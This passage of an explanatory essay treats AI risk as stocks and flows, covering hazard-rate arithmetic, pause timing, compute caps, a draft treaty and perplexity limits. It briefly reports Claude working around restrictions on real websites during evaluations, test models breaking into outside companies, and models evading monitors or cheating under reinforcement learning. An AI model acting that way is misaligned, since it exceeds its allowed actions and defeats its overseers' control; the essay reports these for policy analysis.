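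### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner opposed trying to stop the spread of AI abilities. As an ability gets cheaper, she argued, more and more people can build it, so stopping them all requires increasingly intrusive controls. She called the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wanted governments to use it to strengthen their defences.

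Pilz and colleagues had made a similar point about the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. They wanted leading developers to tell governments about such abilities early, so that governments could work on defences or tighten controls on other things an attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which works whichever model the customer has used.

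Mythos Preview was an early test of this approach. Anthropic initially gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models reached attackers. This is good evidence that a head start of a few months can be useful. But the total counts vulnerabilities found, and doesn't show how many repairs reached users before GLM-5.3 arrived.

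A pause by the leading companies could use up this head start. If they stopped for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, an eight-month lead would shrink to two. Rivals that depend on distillation might slow down too, so the loss could be smaller. Pilz and colleagues think a pause works best when few developers can build the dangerous models, and that a long pause would need worldwide coordination and strict control of computing power.

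Adaptation also has to be possible in the time available. A software company can repair a browser in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease within eight months would be extraordinarily fast. Toner's approach is therefore much more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare to restrict abilities that strongly favour attackers, because there may be too little time to write a rule once such an ability appears.

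## When does AI risk behave like a flow?

AI risk behaves like a flow when it comes from what people and AI systems are doing at the time and ends when they stop. A yearly chance of catastrophe can work this way. Each year of exposure lowers humanity's overall chance of survival, but a year that passes without a catastrophe doesn't add to the risk in later years. Other AI risks come from passing a dangerous point once, and delay can raise or lower these risks depending on what people do with the time.

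### A risk that leaves no residue

The hazard rate, δ (delta), is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T years is:

S(T) = exp(−∫δ dt)

S now stands for survival, not for the stock in the bathtub equation. The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period, so it equals δ × T when the hazard rate is constant.

Suppose AI carries a hazard of 1% a year until developers adopt precautions that make it completely safe, and they put this off for five years. The hazard adds up to 0.05, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.05), or 95.1%. Nothing done after the fifth year can raise that overall chance. But the people who reach year six are no worse off than if developers had acted on the first day, because they face no further hazard and have nothing left over from the delay to remove.

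Five years of flat carbon dioxide emissions are practically certain to add just under 0.1 °C of warming, which everyone alive afterwards lives with, whereas the harm from AI hazard over the same period is either total or nil.

The hazard is also much harder to measure than the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, because five dangerous years can pass without a catastrophe. Surviving five years is therefore only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose someone thinks a hazard of 1% a year and one of 10% a year are equally likely. The chance of surviving five years is 95% in the first case and 61% in the second, so survival should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 61%.

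In a mixed case, the hazard rate rises with something that accumulates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites environmental economics research, going back to the 1970s, in which the chance of catastrophe depends on a stock. Suppose a stock grows by one unit a year and each unit adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard. Over five years the hazard climbs from zero to 2% and averages 1%, so the chance of survival is again 95.1%. But here the hazard doesn't vanish when people stop adding to the stock. If the stock is permanent, the hazard stays at 2% and the chance of surviving the next five years is 90.5%. If the stock has an average lifetime of two years, the total remaining chance of catastrophe is about 3.9%.

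So a hazard can be a flow from year to year and still be hard to end, because a stock sustains it. Copies of released model weights would sustain a hazard for decades, while chips would sustain one for a few years.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord took up the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020). State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nuclear war is the standard example, since every year with thousands of missiles on alert carries some chance of one. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it wouldn't, and that danger ended once the test had taken place.

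Gan applies the distinction to a company developing advanced AI. Having a model in use carries a hazard for every month it is in use, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model carries a separate hazard, because nobody yet knows what the new model will do. Over the whole of development:

total hazard = sum of (state hazard at each level × time spent there) + sum of (step hazard of each advance)

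Only the state hazard depends on time, so developing the same models half as fast doubles it and leaves the step hazard unchanged.

Transition risk is neither a stock nor a flow. It depends on how well prepared people are when they cross, not on how long they wait. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 1% a year until it crosses to a safe condition, and the crossing carries a 10% risk. Crossing after five years gives a survival chance of 95.1% × 90%, or 85.6%. Crossing after ten years gives 81.4% if nobody has prepared. To make up for the extra five years of state risk, preparation would have to cut the risk of the crossing from 10% to 5.4%.

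Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe crossing by a larger percentage than that year's hazard. If preparation removes a tenth of the remaining crossing risk each year, the chance of a safe crossing rises from 90% to 91% in the first year, a gain of 1.1%, which is slightly more than the 1% hazard. The second year's gain would be slightly under 1%, so the best time to cross is after one year.

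Gan works through a much more alarming scenario, based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work, and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this hazard is state hazard and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

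A year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early models aren't very dangerous. Safety research during the pause cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate, so this fall is not a finding. If the pause had produced no new safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would have risen slightly, to about 76%.

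A pause at the end would be far more dangerous. The state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month by then, so waiting a month with the strongest model in use and no safety progress would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

### Would faster progress be safer?

If the world is already in a dangerous state, getting out of it quickly might be the safest option. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument about technology in general, with AI as one example.

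Their simplest model assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. For example, there might be a period when people can engineer new diseases but can't yet detect and cure them quickly, with a hazard of 0.5% a year. The chance of getting through this period is 78% if it takes 50 years, and 88% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25. Faster progress lowers the total risk in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level, although it may look riskier at the time because each dangerous technology arrives sooner.

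Stopping partway through is the worst choice in this model, since the hazard then never ends. After 500 years at 0.5% a year, the chance of survival is 8%. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, although going faster could bring it forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect technology to become safe because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, much as pollution has done in some countries as they grew richer. In an illustrative run with 2% growth a year and a hazard of about 0.1% today, the chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%. Even jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

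The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to some power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the length of the transition, so it multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk and speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. That could happen if safety teams can study only one new system properly at a time and several arrive together.

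Most real cases would combine the two kinds of risk. In the invented example below, the power is 2, and at today's speed the state risk adds up to 0.10 and the transition risk to 0.025:

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 19.1% |
| Today's | 0.10 | 0.025 | 11.8% |
| Twice today's | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
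| Four times today's | 0.025 | 0.10 | 11.8% |

The safest speed is twice today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high." In a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they add that any state risk is enough to keep the safest rate above zero.

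But the safest speed, though above zero, could still be far below today's. If the state risk in the example were 0.01 and the transition risk 0.10, the safest speed would be about a third of today's. Someone who thinks that existing dangers are small and that the main danger is building much more capable AI could accept the whole model and still want to slow down. The newsletter's conclusion that risk "is outrun" and not eliminated by waiting goes well beyond what the mathematics shows.

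The model also makes demanding assumptions about policy. It assumes that governments weigh consumption against safety correctly, even if they care little about the distant future. It also assumes that safety spending works well enough that a society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its growth into safety, and that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. If governments respond this well, faster progress can lower even the transition risk for some values of ζ above 1, because it prompts stricter precautions. This works best for precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, and less well for equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

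*Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, criticises Aschenbrenner's first version of the model (2020) for tying risk to consumption. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, and a society that consumes less doesn't necessarily escape them. The 2024 version ties the hazard to technology directly, which answers much of his objection. It still relies on governments doing roughly what they should, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think current policy is far from that.

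For AI, the biggest problem is that the results apply to speeding up all technology equally, while companies are speeding up AI in particular, and some defences may not keep pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They also stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth brings safety in their model. Their argument is a good one against halting all progress indefinitely, but it does little to settle whether to take an extra year over the next generation of AI.

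### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, if all that counts is how long and how well they themselves live. Philosophers call this unusual perspective a person-affecting view, and it gives no weight to people who might be born later.

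The danger of waiting is then ordinary death. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so he uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as:

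(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

On these figures, people should accept any risk below 97%.

The answer changes a great deal if they can wait while safety research continues. If the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% of its current value each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best wait at 8.1 months. At first, waiting reduces the launch risk by 2.1 percentage points a year. But people who die before the launch miss its benefits, and the resulting loss in expected years of life is equivalent to about 1.9 points a year. After 8.1 months the risk has fallen to 18.6%, the two rates are equal, and further waiting does more harm than good.

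A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the level of risk at which it is best to launch. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is again 18.6%. If safety research makes no progress at all, in the model it is best to launch at once even when the risk is 95%, because waiting doesn't lower it. If progress is very fast, the wait is also short, because the risk soon becomes small.

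The best wait is short mainly because of the person-affecting premise. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would replace the 2.5% death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, and safety research continues at the same pace, the best wait in the 20% case is about 29 years. By then the launch risk is under 1%. If the chance is 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile from this impersonal point of view if they reduce existential risk.

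He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch according to the model. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. The pause should end early if the system keeps passing safety tests and last longer if it keeps failing them.

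This advice depends on keeping the finished system contained during the pause. Gan's scenario has the opposite pattern, in which waiting does little harm at the start but is extremely dangerous at the end, because the strongest model is already in use. Bostrom allows for some extra danger. If the death rate doubles to 5% a year once such systems exist, the best pause in the same scenario shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But he models the danger as a higher death rate during the wait and leaves out the chance that the contained system escapes. The calculation should include that chance, because AI models under test have broken into outside companies in the past year.

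Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire besides an overhang. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about them. He adds that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and he thinks most wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

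In Bostrom's defence, he says openly that he is leaving future people out, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström's example of an immediate launch at 95% risk is also an extreme case, in which safety research achieves nothing. If safety research made 10% progress a year, the same starting risk would mean waiting 15.5 years. But the objection about consent applies whatever the numbers are, because a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody, whereas a heart patient decides only about their own operation. Critics have also pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 96% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

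### Harms that end with the activity

Most AI harms so far have been much smaller than extinction, and some stop when people cut off access. Misuse of a hosted model is the clearest case. If a criminal uses one to write scam messages that bring in $1,000 a day, closing the account a month late costs the victims $30,000, and a second month costs about the same. The total harm grows with time, but each day's harm doesn't make the next day's worse. Closing the account stops the losses unless the criminal switches to another model.

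Accidents during testing also behave like a flow. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension immediately prevented further incidents through that access, regardless of how many tests the company had already run.

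Cutting access doesn't repair what has already happened:

| Activity | What stops when access ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | New scams and attacks that use it | Stolen money, leaked data, finished malware |
| Tests with live internet access | New intrusions from those tests | Altered files, copied passwords |
| Doctors relying on AI | Further loss of practice | Weaker skills, until they practise again |
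| Publishing model weights | New releases | Every copy already downloaded |

Some of these traces last much longer than others. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. Malware can keep spreading after the model that wrote it has gone offline. An intrusion is therefore closest to a pure flow when the victim notices quickly and the attacker has taken nothing that stays valuable.

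Tests can also carry a risk that never causes damage. If each of 1,000 tests has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, together they carry a risk of about 1%. If all of them end safely, that risk is over. If the company later restores internet access, the new risk will depend on how capable its models are by then and how well it contains them, not on how many tests it ran before.

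## Could AI have a budget like the one for carbon?

AI probably could not have a budget in the same sense as carbon. A carbon budget relies on the TCRE staying nearly constant, and nobody has found an AI quantity with such a steady link to harm. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model and a score for how well the model predicts text. Governments or companies could base useful limits on either, but would have to keep revising them.

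Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to budget. Governments can measure most emissions from records of how much coal, oil and gas people burn. Each tonne adds about the same amount of warming no matter who emits it or when, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into a single total for all countries and decades. The warming also lasts for centuries, so past emissions continue to count toward that total. Methane's warming doesn't last as long, so a limit on its yearly emissions makes more sense than a fixed total for all time.

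### Counting training computation

Training computation is measurable because developers can count the arithmetic operations their computers perform to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

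This is a threshold for a single model, not a budget. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but can continue training, and its training run doesn't reduce what other developers may use. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the equivalent of 50 million H100s, roughly the world's total at the end of this year, could in principle complete more than 60,000 training runs of 10^25 operations every year.

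A true budget would cap the total computation used across all training runs, but the effects of computation don't add up across models the way the effects of emissions add up across sources. If a thousand universities each train a model with 10^22 operations, they use 10^25 in total and produce a thousand weak models. A company that spends the same 10^25 on one run gets a much stronger model. By contrast, a thousand small boilers warm the planet as much as one power station that emits the same total amount of carbon dioxide.

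The link between computation and ability also changes as methods improve. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is close to the middle estimate for language models up to 2023. A fixed cap then loosens quickly:

| Years after the cap is set | What 10^25 operations are worth at the original efficiency | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
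| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

A carbon budget would have this problem only if a tonne emitted in 2028 caused nine times as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2026.

Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would need to know how fast methods improve. The published range for language models is a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. After two years, the right cap could be from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^24 operations, almost a ninefold difference. Each reduction would also affect smaller developers, who are harder to find and less able to pay for compliance.

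Computation does share some of carbon's persistence, because a trained model stays as capable as it was on the day its training ended.

Outsiders have also struggled to estimate how much computation developers use. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was far less than outsiders had assumed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above 10^26 operations, so most of this year's Claude models seem to fall below its threshold.

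### A treaty to ban large training runs

The most detailed proposal for a strict cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agreed to halt the development of more capable general AI.

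The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Countries would have to monitor smaller runs, down to 10^22. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to be kept in a facility that inspectors could check. Because better methods would undermine these limits, the treaty would also prohibit research that makes AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect.

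Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty could prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but that further advances could make it inadequate. The chip limit illustrates this argument from accumulation. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could match the result of that run in about 67 days. Governments that waited those three years would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and there would be many more chips to find.

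Verification is already difficult. If 1% of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 stayed hidden, they would be equivalent to 6,600 H100s and could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in less than five days. They would still need a building and several megawatts of power, which inspectors could look for. Research is much harder to police, since a small team can discover a better method and describe it in a few pages.

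On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's disclosure suggests secret projects might need fewer chips than the planners of such agreements had thought. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have used more. He guesses that training a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. If he is right, a ban at 10^24 would still leave a hundredfold margin, which would last about four years if efficiency tripled annually. This is only an outsider's guess, but it suggests that the treaty's limits are not yet obsolete.

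Enforcement is the larger obstacle. If inspectors found a secret data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, other governments might have no safe way to shut it down. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

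### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI wants to limit what models can do instead of how much computation they use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed on 30 November that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to check that companies comply.

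The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

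A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92, and one that gave each one 50% would score 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. He expects further transformative abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

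OpenAI's scores have been falling much faster this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, finds that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and have fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's o3 model scored roughly 0.90 in 2025, and going from there to 0.70 would have taken nine years at the old rate but takes about 15 months at the new one.

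OpenAI measured these scores on a small sample of its own code. Ord worries that the acceleration may partly be an artefact of companies now training their models on more code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this, and a comparison of open-weight models found similar results for code and ordinary web text.

Perplexity limits would work as a series of checkpoints, not as a budget. One company's progress towards 0.70 would not reduce anyone else's allowance, so companies could avoid the argument over shares that has kept governments from dividing up the carbon budget. But the limit would not restrict how many models companies built below it, or how widely people used them.

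Companies would first have to agree on how to count. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and the logarithms for the whole page add up to −180. If one company's software splits the page into 200 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.60, which appears to be far past the limit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. An auditor could correct for this by testing every model on the same private text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

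### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December and published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

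The figures for four OpenAI models, as Faisal reports them, support the first complaint. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points, which is more than a year of normal progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer.

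In an extreme case, a company could game a limit on perplexity with a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect people to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler tricks. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

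A perplexity cap could also lead companies to start from smaller models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat when cheating works. Larsen and colleagues think existing models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better AI despite the cap. They still support a cap because it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a standard to improve on. They would like it to cover better training methods too, so that unused methods don't create an overhang.

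Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: an ability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would catch progress that perplexity misses, but each has problems. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when people are testing them, which would make their test results less reliable. Perplexity, which scores a raw model's predictions, should be harder to fake, because the model's training so far has rewarded only accurate prediction. Using perplexity alongside Kaplan's measures would be sensible.

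### Speed limits

Other proposals limit how fast AI improves, without setting a final level. Amodei wants the law to include a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

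In an invented example, each model needs 90 days of work to produce the next, and none of that work can start during the waiting period. Without a wait, a company gets through about four generations a year. A 14-day wait reduces that to 3.5, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller because older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain 21 points in that time.

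A limit on how fast models improve suits AI better than a fixed total does, because regulators can adjust it without knowing what level of capability is dangerous. But it only delays any danger, since a company that obeys it can keep making its models more capable forever. A carbon budget, by contrast, implies that net emissions must eventually stop.

### Does anything in AI play the part of the TCRE?

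An AI equivalent of the TCRE would have to link a quantity people can count to the harm it causes. This takes two steps, one linking the quantity to AI's abilities and the other linking those abilities to harm.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the first step for perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Perplexity and release date together predicted ability well. But at a fixed perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement of the best open-weight models. If the climate worked like this, the planet would keep warming at about half its present speed after carbon dioxide emissions stopped.

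A perplexity cap could therefore slow progress by at most half, though that maximum could be anywhere from a quarter to about two-thirds. Ivanov isn't sure that this estimate holds for closed models. It could also change under a cap, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

The TCRE is uncertain by about a factor of two, but its true value should be roughly the same next year, so better research can narrow the uncertainty. The ratio of AI ability to perplexity, or to training computation, keeps changing, and better research can't make it constant.

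The second step is even less certain. A limit on ability scores would avoid the problem of methods improving, but nobody knows how much harm another point adds. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Harm also depends on safeguards, who has access and how well defenders have prepared, so a model of the same ability could be much more dangerous in one year than in another.

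Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, made a similar comparison in an interview with Reuters in May 2023. He said it was easy to recommend what to do about climate change (stop burning carbon) but not at all clear what to do about AI. His second point is less true now because the proposals of the past year include specific limits to debate, though none is as simple as stopping emissions.

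AI policymakers may have more to learn from how people agree on climate evidence than from the carbon budget itself. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt argued in the Financial Times in 2023 that AI needed its own version of the IPCC, an independent body that would tell governments what AI can do and where it is heading. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members. For the carbon budget, the IPCC could draw on published models and temperature records. An AI panel would have much less evidence to draw on, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured perplexity on their own private data.
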